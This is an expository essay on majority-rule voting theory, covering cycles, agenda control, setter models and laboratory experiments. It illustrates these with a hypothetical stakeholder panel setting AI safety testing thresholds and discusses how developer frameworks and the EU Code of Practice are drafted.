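Large developers and public-interest groups win the first vote, which extends testing to nearly all models. Public-interest groups and small developers win the second, which makes the tests as strict as possible but exempts almost half of the models. Large and small developers then vote to abolish testing. Each majority prefers its proposal to the previous one, yet all three blocs end up further from their ideals than they started. If somebody now proposed (5,6) again, it would win by 100 votes to 0.

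From (5,9.5), large and small developers could instead move the panel to (0,5.5) by 65 votes to 35. Public-interest groups and small developers could then move it to (10,0) by 60 to 40. From there, large developers and public-interest groups would support (10,10), the strictest tests for every model, by 75 to 25. Every combination on the two scales other than (0,0) and (10,0) beats at least one of those two corners, so the panel can get from (5,6) to any combination in at most four votes.

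### What McKelvey and Schofield proved

The example illustrates a general result that the political scientist Richard McKelvey published in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). The result assumes majority voting between pairs of proposals, at least two dimensions, and voters who prefer whatever is closer to their ideal. If no point is stable, voting can lead from any point to any other, and back again, through a finite series of proposals in which each beats the one before it.

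Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, call the smallest circle that meets every median line the yolk. If the median lines have no common point, the yolk's radius r is greater than zero. In the example, its centre is at about (5, 6.15) and its radius is about 1.85.

The first step in the argument is to show that, from any point, a majority will support a move further from the centre of the yolk. Some median line always has both the point and the centre on the same side. Reflecting the point in that line gives a point further from the centre. The original point loses to every point between itself and its reflection, so a majority will support a move to just short of the reflection. For example, the first vote above moves from (5,6) to (5,9.5), just short of the reflection of (5,6) in the line at coverage 8, which is (5,10).

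The process can then start again from the new point. With the right choice of line, each reflection raises the square of the distance from the centre by at least 4r², so the series can go as far out as needed. Any point beats every other point that is more than 2r further from the centre than it is, so once the series has gone far enough out, the intended destination wins the next vote directly. The path to (0,0) shows the outward movement, with distances from the centre of about 0.15, 3.35, 5.04 and 7.92.

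McKelvey's second theorem, in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), doesn't need distance-based preferences. It assumes only that each voter's preferences change continuously from point to point and that no two voters' preferences coincide in any small region. Almost any two points are then in the same cycle, unless the preferences meet extremely restrictive conditions at the cycle's boundary. The theorem also covers some rules other than one person, one vote, including those under which exactly one side can decide whenever voters split into two sides. The panel's rule is of this kind if each bloc counts as a voter, because any two blocs defeat the third.

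People often confuse these results with a theorem in Schofield's *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games* (1978), which applies to smooth preferences and, as Miller explains, to paths along which policy changes continuously. In two dimensions, such a path more or less stays within the region where no change would help one voter without hurting another, which in the example is the triangle between the three ideal points. Large developers and public-interest groups would support raising coverage gradually from 6, but once it reached 8 both would oppose going further. They accept 9.5 in the first vote only because the alternative is 6. This limit on paths applies to two dimensions, so a panel that sets three separate levels, for biological, cyber and autonomy risks, can't rely on it.

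McKelvey proved that paths exist, but not that a panel will follow one or how likely it is to do so. His 1976 paper, as quoted by Bhattacharya and Ciardiello, says it is "theoretically possible to design voting procedures" that lead from any point to any other. Somebody has to make the right proposals in the right order, and the same cycle that contains a path to (0,0) also contains paths back. In *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) describe a split among political scientists, some of whom thought such results made a science of politics impossible while others were more optimistic. Miller, writing much later, thinks talk of chaos may be exaggerated, partly because real voting seems fairly stable and predictable.

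### Voters who look ahead

The path assumes that everyone votes sincerely at each step, so large developers accept (5,9.5) for a small gain and ignore what may follow. Feld and colleagues note that voters can do little else if proposals arrive one at a time and nobody knows what is coming. Suppose instead that the agenda is announced, so the panel knows from the start that it will vote on (5,9.5), then (10,5.5), then (0,0), and that everybody knows everybody else's preferences.

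Public-interest groups can then work out that if (10,5.5) wins the second vote, it will lose the third to (0,0). So they vote against it, although they prefer it to (5,9.5), and (5,9.5) then beats (0,0) by 75 votes to 25. Large developers and public-interest groups can foresee this, so they still vote for (5,9.5) in the first round. Strategic voting keeps the tests, but the panel ends up with wider coverage than any bloc wants.

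More cautious voters might not leave (5,6). Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, considered voters who refuse to support a change if the new proposal could then lose to something they like less than the present one. He proved that if there are finitely many options and nobody is indifferent between any two, some option is always stable among such voters. A second theorem covers continuous spaces like the panel's. In the example, (5,6) is stable in his sense. Large developers would reject (5,9.5), because (10,5.5) could follow. For every other proposal that beats (5,6), at least one of its supporters has a similar reason to hold back.

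This caution can make an option stable even when every voter prefers another. In Rubinstein's example, each voter fears what the preferred option might lead to. He admits that this fear can be irrational, since the outcome a voter dreads may be just as easy to reach from the present position. His theorems show that stability is possible when voters look one step ahead, but not that stakeholders on a real panel would reason this way.

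### Limits on proposals

McKelvey's theorems also assume no limit on how many proposals the panel considers or how different they are. A limit on the number would have to be very low to protect this panel, since three votes are enough to abolish testing. A limit on the size of changes would protect it more. If no proposal could change either number by more than 2, all three steps of the path would be prohibited, though a longer path might remain. A later section discusses how far outcomes can drift under such limits.

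The panel could also link the two numbers, for instance by considering only proposals in which stringency equals coverage. All the options then lie on one line, along which preferences are single-peaked. Each bloc prefers the point on the line closest to its ideal. That point is (5,5) for large developers, (8,8) for public-interest groups and (3.5,3.5) for small developers. The median, (5,5), beats every other point on the line. But it would lose to (5,6) by 75 votes to 25 if anyone could propose that, so the panel has to keep enforcing the restriction. A different line could also produce a different winner. If coverage were fixed at 8, the winner would be (5,8).

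Issues can be linked without a formal rule. If people's general attitude to caution determined what they proposed on every risk, three or more thresholds might behave almost like one. *Ideology and existence of 50% majority equilibria in Multidimensional spatial voting Models* gives a related mathematical result. It starts from the configuration of voters that is worst for stability, then restricts proposals to a few "ideological" dimensions with random links to the individual issues. As the number of issues grows to infinity, a stable point almost surely exists at the average voter's position. A safety panel has only a handful of issues, so the result suggests a possible source of stability but does not guarantee it.

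### Preferences that are not circles

Distance is a crude measure of what people want, and it fits these two thresholds badly when coverage is 0. No model is then tested, so the stringency of the tests makes no difference. The points (0,0), (5,0) and (10,0) are the same policy, but the indifference circles treat them as far apart. Suppose each bloc instead judged "no tests" by whichever of these equivalent points was nearest to its ideal. For small developers that point would be (5,0), 2 steps away, and they would prefer no tests to (5,6). All three votes on the path would still pass, but the outcome would no longer be worse for everybody.

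Unequal weights can break the path. If large developers counted a step in coverage as one and a half steps in stringency, as in an earlier variant of the example, (0,0) would be 12.17 from their ideal point and (10,5.5) only 8.84, so they would reject the third step. In that variant, Q, at (7,6), was the Condorcet winner among P, Q and R. But large developers and public-interest groups would both prefer (7,7) to Q, so Q would still lose to it, and the full space would still have no stable point. McKelvey's second theorem gives reason to expect other cycles even when a particular one disappears.

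Cycles can arise even when preferences aren't based on distance. Crès and Tvede (2025), in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, mention self-interested people voting on how to divide a cake. Whatever the division, everyone except one person can agree to take that person's share and divide it among themselves. A panel that also had to divide the cost of testing among its members would face the same problem, however sensible their views on safety were.

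### Voters who leave comparisons undecided

So far, every bloc has been able to rank any two proposals, however small the difference. For example, large developers vote for (0,0) over (10,5.5) because it is 0.14 steps closer to their ideal, even though both are more than 8 steps away. Real stakeholders might have no preference between the two.

In a working paper dated 29 October 2025, Crès and Tvede ask how much indecision would make majority voting stable. They measure how widely the directions from the status quo to the proposals a voter definitely prefers are spread. With ordinary indifference circles, these directions extend up to 90 degrees either side of the direction to the voter's ideal. If every voter's definitely preferred directions always lie less than 45 degrees from some central direction, there is a proposal that no majority would replace, whatever the number of thresholds.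 With fewer thresholds the limit is higher, at 60 degrees for two and about 54.7 for three.

The proof relies on any two majorities having a voter in common. If one majority wants to move to A and another to B, the shared voter prefers both to the status quo, so A and B both lie in that voter's cone. With two thresholds and a limit of 60 degrees, the directions to A and B are therefore less than 120 degrees apart. Such directions can't surround the status quo, because at least two of them would have to be 120 degrees or more apart. Majorities may still want to leave some points, but a fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one point that no majority wants to leave.

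Voters can meet the condition by supporting a change only if it brings a clear improvement. In one of Crès and Tvede's illustrations, considering an alternative takes effort, so voters support it only if it reduces the distance to their ideal by a certain percentage. The 60-degree limit corresponds to an improvement of more than 13.4%. The figure rises to 18.4% for three thresholds and to 29.3% for the 45-degree limit, which works for any number of thresholds.

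If the panel requires an improvement of just over 13.4%, it has a stable point at about (5,6.27), the point with the smallest total distance to the three ideal points. Large developers and public-interest groups are each 3.46 away from it. Their best joint alternative is (5,8), which is 3 away from both, but that improvement of 13.4% falls just short. The path from (5,6) to no tests would also fail at the first vote, because (5,9.5) is only 7% closer to the ideals of its two supporters.

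Crès and Tvede describe the necessary indecision as modest, but whether it is modest depends on its source. If voters are unsure of their own ideal points, the 60-degree limit requires an uncertainty half as large as their distance from the status quo. Small developers at (5, 6.27), for example, would have to be unsure of their ideal point by about 2.1 steps in any direction, on scales only 10 steps long.

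Large groups need less indecision to reach a stable outcome. Crès and Tvede simulated 1,000 electorates with ideal points scattered at random around a circle. With 300 voters, the centre was stable on average at an angle of up to 80 degrees, which corresponds to a required improvement of about 1.5%. They conjecture that the hardest case may be three voters deciding two issues, which is the situation of a panel with three disciplined blocs and two thresholds to set.

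The result also depends on how the panel counts undecided voters. In Crès and Tvede's main theorem, they count as votes for the status quo. Suppose instead that they abstain, and that blocs need the same 13.4% margin to vote against a change as to vote for it. A proposal to move from (5,6.27) to (4.55,6.53) would then pass by 40 votes to 0. Large developers would vote for it because it is 15% closer to their ideal, and the other blocs would each be slightly worse off, but not by enough to vote against it. Crès and Tvede extend their result to votes with abstentions, but they assume that anyone who doesn't find a proposal worse than the status quo would definitely prefer a partial move towards it. This doesn't hold for voters who require a minimum improvement, because a small enough move won't meet their margin.

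## Who proposes, in what order, and against which default

When a panel votes on several proposals, someone has to choose the proposals and their order. Political scientists call that person or body the agenda setter. A chair, a regulator or a drafting committee might fill this role, even without a vote. When every proposal loses to some other, as P, Q and R do, the agenda setter's choices can determine the outcome.

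### Choosing the order

Under the amendment procedure, which many legislatures use, the panel votes between two proposals, then between the winner and the next proposal, and adopts the winner of the final vote. With three proposals, the panel votes twice, so the setter only has to choose which proposal to hold back for the second vote. In the running example, Q beats P, R beats Q and P beats R.

If each bloc votes sincerely, for the proposal it prefers in each pair, the one the setter holds back for the second vote always wins. If she holds back P, R beats Q and then loses to P. If she holds back Q, P beats R and then loses to Q. If she holds back R, Q beats P and then loses to R. She can therefore get any of the three results without any change in the blocs' preferences.

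Strategic voters who know the order and each other's rankings work backwards from the second vote. Suppose again that Q meets R first and the winner meets P. In the second vote, Q would beat P but R would lose to P, so the first vote is a choice between Q and P. Small developers like R best, but they prefer Q to P, so they vote for Q. Together with the public-interest groups they have 60 votes, and Q wins both rounds. Anyone who read only the voting record would wrongly conclude that small developers prefer Q to R.

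| Proposal held back | Winner under sincere voting | Winner under strategic voting |
|---|---|---|
| P | P | Q |
| Q | Q | R |
| R | R | P |

The setter can still get any of the three results when voters are strategic, but she needs a different voting order. If she wants P, she should hold back P when voters are sincere and R when they are strategic. If she wrongly expects sincere voting and holds back P, strategic voters will choose Q, which is her worst result if she shares the large developers' ranking.

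### How far a fixed agenda can reach

The setter has more influence over the outcome if she can propose any combination of stringency and coverage. Suppose the default, the policy that applies if no proposal passes, is (5,6). She announces that the panel will vote first between (5,6) and (10,5.5), and then between the winner and (5,9.5).

Strategic voters know that (5,9.5) would beat (5,6) in the second vote but lose to (10,5.5), so the first vote effectively decides between (10,5.5) and (5,9.5). Public-interest groups and small developers prefer (10,5.5), which wins by 60 votes to 40, even though (5,6) would beat it by 65 to 35 in a direct vote. Small developers vote for a proposal they like less than the default because the setter has arranged the votes so that rejecting it leads to (5,9.5), which they like even less.

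In 1984 the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved that if a setter fixes the agenda in advance and everyone votes strategically, she can reach only options that the default does not cover. An option x covers an option y if a majority prefers x to y and every option that beats x also beats y. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) restates this limit in steps, showing that the setter can get her favourite among the options at most two majority votes away from the default. For example, (10,5.5) qualifies because it beats (5,9.5), which beats the default, (5,6). The limit is two steps because strategic voters give up the default only if it would lose to some proposal that survives the rest of the agenda, and the eventual winner must either be that proposal or beat it.

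If the default is (5,6), strategic voters won't end up at (0,0), which means no tests at all, however many proposals the setter lists. All three blocs prefer (5,6) to (0,0), so any majority that prefers a third option to (5,6) also prefers it to (0,0). The default therefore covers (0,0). Sincere voters could still move from (5,6) to (0,0) in three votes.

Shepsle and Weingast (1981), in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, concluded that the majority relation alone reveals little about a majority-rule institution, because the way the institution builds its agenda constrains the outcome. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, identified exactly which options can win under the amendment procedure when voters are strategic. These may be fewer than the uncovered options, which the next section considers as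 a prediction.

The setter has less freedom if the panel must vote on the default last, which Feld and colleagues describe as normal Anglo-American parliamentary practice. The option that survives the earlier votes must then beat the default, (5,6), directly, which rules out (10,5.5) but not (5,9.5). The setter can do no better than to offer, in a single vote, her favourite of the options that beat the default.

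### A setter who adapts as votes come in

Shepsle and Weingast's limit assumes that the setter announces her whole agenda and keeps to it. In practice, a setter can often see how one vote goes before deciding what to propose next. Ali and colleagues model this as a known number of rounds. In each round the setter makes a proposal, the panel votes between it and the current default, and the winner becomes the default for the next round. The panel adopts whatever wins the last round. Everyone anticipates the later rounds, but nobody can make binding promises about them.

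A problem is manipulable if, for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another option that both she and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues prove that if the problem is manipulable and there are enough rounds, the setter gets her favourite whatever the default. When the list of options is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two, the number of rounds she needs is at most one less than the number of options. If the problem isn't manipulable, there are defaults from which she can't get her favourite.

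Their example has four options (w, x, y and z) and a setter who has no vote. Three voters with the following rankings are enough to produce the example.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The default is z, the setter's least favourite. By two votes to one, y beats z, x beats y, and w beats x. So from any option except w, the setter can propose something that she and a majority prefer, which makes the problem manipulable. With a fixed agenda, the best she could get is x. She couldn't get w because z covers it, meaning that z beats w and so does y, the only option that beats z.

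Suppose instead that she has three rounds and can adapt. In the last round, she will propose her favourite among the options that beat the current default. She gets w if the default is x, x if it is y, and only y if it is z. By the same reasoning, with two rounds left she can move the panel from y to w, but from z only to x.

She therefore opens by proposing y. The voters know that accepting y leads to w and rejecting it leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they accept. In the second round she proposes x, and the voters again know that accepting it leads to w and rejecting it leads to x. The same two accept, and in the third round they vote for w over x.

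All three voters prefer the original default, z, to w. They can't keep z by rejecting the first proposal, because the setter would then use the two remaining rounds to reach x, which voters 1 and 3 like even less than w. The setter would make the same three proposals to sincere voters, who would also accept them, but for a different reason than strategic voters do.

Her power disappears if the problem is no longer manipulable. Ali and colleagues change the majority's preferences so that x beats w and z, and w beats y. The setter can't improve on x, so starting from z she gets x, however many rounds there are. Here she would do better if she could commit to a fixed agenda of w followed by y. Voters who rejected w would then face y, which a majority likes less. Without the commitment, they know she would propose x instead, so they can safely reject w.

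### Why a third threshold matters

In the spatial model, problems with three or more dimensions are almost always manipulable. With three thresholds, a problem is manipulable if no four ideal points, including the setter's, lie in one plane. If four do, moving one of them slightly will usually take it out of the plane. Because the options are continuous, the setter may not reach her ideal exactly, but with enough rounds she can get as close to it as she likes.

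The argument is geometric. For any policy other than the setter's ideal, there is a plane through that policy perpendicular to the direction of her ideal. Small moves within this plane barely affect her. Some majority will want such a move unless the voters are arranged around the policy with the kind of symmetry that Plott's condition requires, which is rare. The setter proposes the move that the majority wants, tilted slightly towards her ideal. If the tilt is small enough, both she and the majority gain.

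With two thresholds, the plane becomes a line, and the median voter on it may block every move. A problem with two thresholds is never manipulable if the setter's ideal lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideals. Suppose the setter wants (1,1), very light tests for very few models, and the default, R, is (4,4). R lies on the line from (1,1) to the public-interest groups' ideal at (8,8), so any proposal closer to the setter's ideal is further from the groups' ideal. R also lies on the line between the two developer blocs' ideals, so no proposal is better for both blocs, and no majority will support a change that the setter wants.

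A third threshold, such as how often developers must repeat their tests, would normally remove this protection. Ali and colleagues point out that a setter can gain by adding an issue even if that issue's default is already what she wants. A chair who seems to be adding issues for completeness may therefore be increasing her own power.

Letting the panel decide who pays for testing has the same effect, because the setter can shift costs to a few members whose votes she doesn't need and make everyone else better off. The problem is then manipulable under any voting rule that gives no single voter a veto. Requiring a supermajority only slows the setter down. With n voters and q votes required, she needs at most n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. If the panel's 100 votes belonged to 100 independent people, four rounds would be enough when 75 votes are required, and ten when 90 are.

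### Deadlines and rival proposers

These results hold only when there is a single setter and everyone can foresee the last round. Ali and colleagues contrast them with models by Diermeier and Fong and by Anesi and Seidmann, in which bargaining has no deadline. In Anesi and Seidmann's model, bargaining ends only when the setter proposes the current default or loses a vote.

In the four-option example, a panel at y would now reject x, because the voters know the setter would go on from x to w, and a majority prefers y to w. A setter who starts from z therefore gets nothing better than y. A deadline helps her because it lets her stop at x in the last round, when the voters know she can't go any further. Ali and colleagues show that a setter does at least as well with several rounds and a deadline as with a single round, and at least as well with a single round as with no deadline. She may therefore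 gain by inventing a deadline.

If the right to propose passes from one person to another, the last proposer may gain most. In Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo's model of pork-barrel spending, the final proposer is effectively a dictator. Ali and colleagues, who cite this model, leave open what happens when a committee controls the agenda, or when voters form blocs so that the agenda setter can't play them off against each other. Voting in three disciplined blocs would not by itself protect the safety panel, since the four-option example needs only three voters.

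Evidence from real legislatures also suggests that procedural authority brings power. Ali and colleagues cite Berry and Fowler, who found that committee chairs in the US Congress have disproportionate influence on policy, and Fouirnaies, who found that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural authority. But this influence falls far short of dictatorship. Real chairs don't know every member's preferences, and members may punish a chair who exploits the position.

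### Take it or leave it

An agenda setter can have great power even with one proposal, one vote and a single scale on which the majority has a clear favourite. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies public budgets that an official proposes and voters can only approve or reject. Voters can't reject the proposal and wait for the median voter's preferred budget, because nobody else may propose it. Each voter accepts any proposal at least as good for them as the default.

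Suppose a statute fixes coverage again, so the panel decides only stringency and the median is 5. The setter wants 9. If the default is 0, meaning no rule, small developers are 5 steps from the default and 4 from her proposal. They join the public-interest groups in voting for 9, which passes 60 to 40. If the default is 3, small developers are only 2 steps from it, so the highest value they will accept is 7.

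The table compares her with a setter who wants 1. Like Romer and Rosenthal, it assumes that indifferent voters accept the proposal.

| Default | Threshold if the setter wants 9 | Threshold if the setter wants 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 |

The default can change the outcome even when the voters and their preferences stay the same. With no rule as the default, the threshold can be 9 or 1 depending on who makes the proposal, but when the default is 5, no proposer can change it.

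Raising the default from 0 to 3 raises the adopted threshold if the setter wants lenient tests, but lowers it if she wants strict ones. Campaigners for a modest legal minimum therefore need to consider who will make the next proposal. Romer and Rosenthal noticed the same paradox in budgets. An official who wants to spend as much as possible gains most when rejection would mean no spending, because voters will approve a very large budget to avoid that. Most voters can be better off if the official may levy some tax without asking them, because they could then reject a large budget and still have some spending.

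Romer and Rosenthal suggested Oregon's school districts as a test of their model. Without a vote, each district could levy an amount based on its 1916 spending and increased by 6% a year. The default therefore varied widely between districts, and school boards couldn't control it.

The model assumes that there is only one vote, that everyone takes part, and that the setter knows what everyone wants. Rosenthal (2012) acknowledged in *The Setter Model* that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". A setter unsure how small developers would vote might ask for less than 9, because a defeat would leave her with 0.

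### Who drafts AI thresholds now

Developers write their own safety frameworks and adopt them without a vote by outsiders. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, as a "voluntary framework". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic revised it twice in April and once in May, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July.

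Such revisions can affect central commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0 changed the policy substantially. Regulators, competitors and the public had no vote on either version. The policy has a section on external review of the company's risk reports, but that review doesn't give outsiders a vote on the rules.

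The voting model therefore applies to these frameworks only by analogy. A developer has more control than the model's agenda setter, who needs a majority to pass a proposal, because the developer can change its policy without anyone else's approval. If it makes no change, its existing policy remains in force, subject to the law. Employees, customers and investors can object or leave, which may constrain the developer, but no rule requires it to count their views.

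The model fits better when legislators use company frameworks as a starting point. GovAI writes that these frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Legislators do vote, so a developer that drafts an early framework may influence which options they consider. But legislators can amend the text or start over, so developers don't have the monopoly on proposals that Romer and Rosenthal's setter has.

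Many more people took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is meant to help developers apply the AI Act correctly. The European Commission's AI Office chose independent experts to chair four working groups. The Commission reported that nearly 1,000 people attended the opening online plenary. It also invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs. Participants could comment in meetings or send written comments within two weeks. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, the Commission reported, and polled participants interactively. For the third draft, the Commission announced workshops for representatives of member states.

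The participants did not vote on the text. The European Commission made the chairs responsible for synthesising the submissions, so the chairs controlled the wording without needing majority approval. They could still take participants' preferences into account, but if those preferences formed a cycle, no draft could have been the majority's choice over every alternative, and the chairs would have had to use their own judgement.

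The chairs did need the Commission's approval. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act* explains that the Commission could approve a code or reject it and develop an alternative. This resembles Romer and Rosenthal's model, with the Commission as the voter and its own alternative as the default. The worse that alternative seemed to the Commission, the more freedom the chairs would have had. The resemblance is loose because the Commission's AI Office had appointed the chairs, and officials could object to successive drafts before the text was final. EU institutions do vote on thresholds in legislation, which a later section covers.

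### Changing the procedure

The simplest way to end a setter's monopoly is to let every panel member make proposals. This works well on a single scale. If the setter proposes 9 against a default of 0, small developers can propose 5, which beats both. With two thresholds, however, every proposal loses to some other proposal, so the panel still needs a rule for when proposals close. A member who can make the last proposal may then have much of the setter's former power.

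Ending the talks at the first successful proposal doesn't solve the problem either. Ali and colleagues prove that if a single setter adapts to strategic voters, the result is the same as when the panel can go on to amend that proposal.

The panel could also draw the order by lot. With sincere voting on P, Q and R, each proposal would then have a one-in-three chance of winning. Nobody would control the order, but chance would pick the threshold, and members could still improve their odds by changing the list. If someone adds a near copy of P at (4.1,8), R wins only if it comes last, so its chance falls to one in four. P and its copy together keep their one-in-three chance, and Q's rises to five in twelve. Public-interest groups, who like Q best, would therefore gain from submitting this copy of another bloc's favourite. Leaving a proposal off the list can matter even more, because (5,6) beats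 P, Q and R and would win in any order if it were listed.

Rotating the right to propose gives each bloc a turn. The advantages of proposing may even out over many similar decisions, but not if one decision matters far more than the others. A panel that sets a threshold once and keeps it for years would mostly argue about which bloc had the last turn.

A neutral default protects voters from take-it-or-leave-it offers. On a single scale, the best default is the median, where no setter can gain anything. But setting it there requires knowing the median, which the panel holds the vote partly to find out. With two thresholds, no default is equally secure, because for any combination some majority would prefer a different one. Keeping the existing policy as the default avoids this choice, but for a new risk the existing policy may be no rule at all. In the single-scale example, having no rule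 as the default lets a setter get exactly what they want, whether that is 9 or 1.

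## How often cycles occur and how far outcomes drift

Three votes took the example panel from a compromise to no tests at all. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether real groups have this problem. Some think majority cycles make voting results arbitrary, while others think cycles are rare or make little difference.

### Riker and his critics

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker argued against the idea that government policy should be whatever the people want. If every policy loses to some other policy, he reasoned, there is nothing that the people want, and the result of a vote depends on the procedure and on whoever controls it. He concluded that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty" (quoted in Ingham 2013, *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*). Riker thought elections could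 do no more than let voters remove officials.

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that cycles hardly matter. He accepted that they exist, but expected that in a large electorate they would involve only small differences between proposals near the centre, which nobody would find worth fighting over. Gerry Mackie went further in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that Riker had his facts wrong and that cycles rarely arise. Mackie also claimed that laboratory experiments had falsified the theorems about voting on several issues, because the committees in those experiments reached stable decisions.

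Ingham replies that Mackie confuses majority cycles, which are patterns of preferences, with cycles of decisions, in which a group adopts a, replaces it with b and then c, and eventually returns to a. The pattern can exist without the decisions. The safety panel could adopt (5,6) and keep it for ten years, even if members holding 75 of its 100 votes preferred (5,8) throughout. The experimenters deliberately gave committee members preferences for which no option beats all the others, to see what the committees would do. A stable decision in such an experiment is evidence about behaviour and can't refute a theorem about preferences.

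Ingham also thinks Riker drew the wrong lesson. People who vote on policy themselves have some control over it even when majority preferences form a cycle, since any majority can block a proposal. If officials decide on their behalf, it is less clear what following the public's wishes would mean. By the same reasoning, a regulator who promises to set the threshold "most stakeholders want" may be promising something impossible.

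### How far strategic voters can drift

Feld and colleagues give Tullock's intuition about small differences a precise geometric basis using the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its radius, r, measures how far the voters are from having a stable outcome. A proposal beats any other that is more than 2r further from the yolk's centre.

This rule also limits the uncovered set, the set of options that no other option covers. The uncovered set is a reasonable prediction of where voting will end up, because any option outside it has a rival that a majority prefers and that is no easier to defeat. Feld and colleagues cite McKelvey's 1986 work showing that several kinds of competition lead to outcomes in this set.

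McKelvey also showed that the uncovered set lies within 4r of the yolk's centre. A proposal y that is more than 4r from the centre loses to the centre. It also loses to anything that beats the centre, because any such rival is at most 2r from the centre, which puts y more than 2r further out. The centre therefore covers y, so y is not in the uncovered set.

In the running example, r is about 1.85, so the limit is 7.42 steps from the centre. This excludes only small areas near the corners (0,0) and (10,0), totalling less than 1% of the possible combinations.

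The triangle between the three ideal points gives a tighter limit. For any combination outside the triangle, the nearest point on its edge is better for all three blocs, so it covers that combination. The uncovered set must therefore lie inside the triangle, which takes up 18% of the square. But the triangle stretches from 2 to 8 on both scales, so the panel still couldn't predict its thresholds with much confidence.

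### Many voters and a few blocs

*Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice* (Grofman and Feld, 1992) compares groups of three and nine voters. With three voters, the yolk is the circle that just fits inside the triangle formed by their ideal points. With nine voters whose ideal points are spaced evenly around a circle, the yolk is very small compared with the area those points enclose.

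The yolk shrinks because extra voters fill the gaps. If three voters are evenly spaced around a circle, a median line can pass halfway between the centre and the edge. With nine, every median line has to pass closer to the centre, because a line halfway out would have at least five voters on one side and so would not be a median line.

The table shows the effect for voters evenly spaced around a circle of radius 4, centred on (5,5). The last column gives a lower bound on the number of votes sincere voters need to move the outcome from the centre to a corner, such as no tests at all. The bound uses Feld and colleagues' result that k votes can move an outcome at distance d from the centre to at most d + 2kr from it.

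| Independent voters | Yolk radius | Limit on the uncovered set (4r) | Votes needed to reach a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 8.00 | at least 2 |
| 9 | 0.69 | 2.78 | at least 6 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | at least 15 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.25 | at least 57 |

With 101 voters, the uncovered set lies within a quarter of a step of the centre. The group would have no stable point, but few people would care which combination in that set it chose. An agenda setter who wanted to abolish testing would have to win at least 57 votes in a row.

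Real voters are less evenly spread. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in most large groups and think it probably shrinks as new ideal points are added, but they do not claim to have proved this. The shrinkage also depends on the new voters having positions of their own. The safety panel has 100 votes but only three positions, so its yolk is the same as that of a three-member panel. Even if the members of each bloc voted independently, the yolk would stay about the same size if their ideals remained clustered around those three points. The same applies to a parliament with hundreds of seats and three disciplined parties.

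The geometry therefore gives a panel of a few blocs little of the reassurance it gives a large assembly. By the formula, moving from (5,6) to (0,0) takes at least three votes, and the path in the example took exactly three.

### Outward and inward moves

An agenda setter finds it much easier to move a group towards the centre than away from it. Feld and colleagues prove that a single vote can bring the outcome inside the yolk from any default outside it, and that two votes are enough to move from any default to any chosen point closer to the centre. Both results hold for sincere and strategic voters, whatever the size of the yolk.

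Moving outward takes large swings from one side of the space to the other. On the path to no tests, for example, stringency goes from 5 to 10 and then to 0. As the group gets further from the centre, winning proposals lie in fewer of the outward directions, so reaching a point often takes more votes than the minimum in the table. With three voters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, reaching a point just under 4r from the centre takes at least three votes, while the formula gives a minimum of two.

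A limit on the size of each change is especially effective because it rules out the large swings. Feld and colleagues give an example in which the yolk has radius 1 and no proposal may be more than 6 units from the current one. A group 10 units from the centre can then move outward by at most 0.58 in one vote, compared with 2 without the rule. At 30 units, it can move outward by at most 0.20. In general, a vote under such a rule can raise the square of the distance from the centre by at most twice the yolk's radius times the maximum step.

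Suppose the safety panel limited each change to a straight-line distance of 2 units. Moving directly from (5,6) to (0,0) would take four steps if no votes were needed. An agenda setter who had to win a majority at each step would need at least nine, and a path might not exist. Feld and colleagues suspect that with two issues, such a limit completely blocks outward movement beyond some distance, though they did not try to prove it. They don't expect the same protection with three or more issues.

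Their calculations also assume that the setter knows everyone's preferences and that voters will support any proposal they like even slightly more than the current one. If either assumption fails, she has less control than the formulas suggest.

### Laboratory committees

Experiments can show where small groups end up when the theory doesn't identify a stable point. The best-known are reported in Fiorina and Plott's *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978). They had committees of five choose a point in a two-dimensional space by majority vote and paid each member according to the point chosen, so the members' preferences were fixed and the experimenters knew them.

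Fiorina and Plott compared the results with predictions from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. The core consistently predicted best when it contained a point. Even without a stable point, the committees' choices did not spread across the whole space and were much more predictable than a reader of McKelvey's theorem might have expected.

*Experiments on the Core* (1981) accepts that committees usually choose a stable point, or something near it, if there is one. But it presents experiments with new committees, which could discuss matters freely, as evidence that a committee's choice also depends on other factors.

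Most experimental committees make only one decision, whereas a safety panel would probably revisit its thresholds every year or two. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) tested something closer to this by having the same committees decide repeatedly, using two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of preferences. Over time, their choices moved away from the core. Again, there was no noticeable difference in how committees behaved with and without an empty core.

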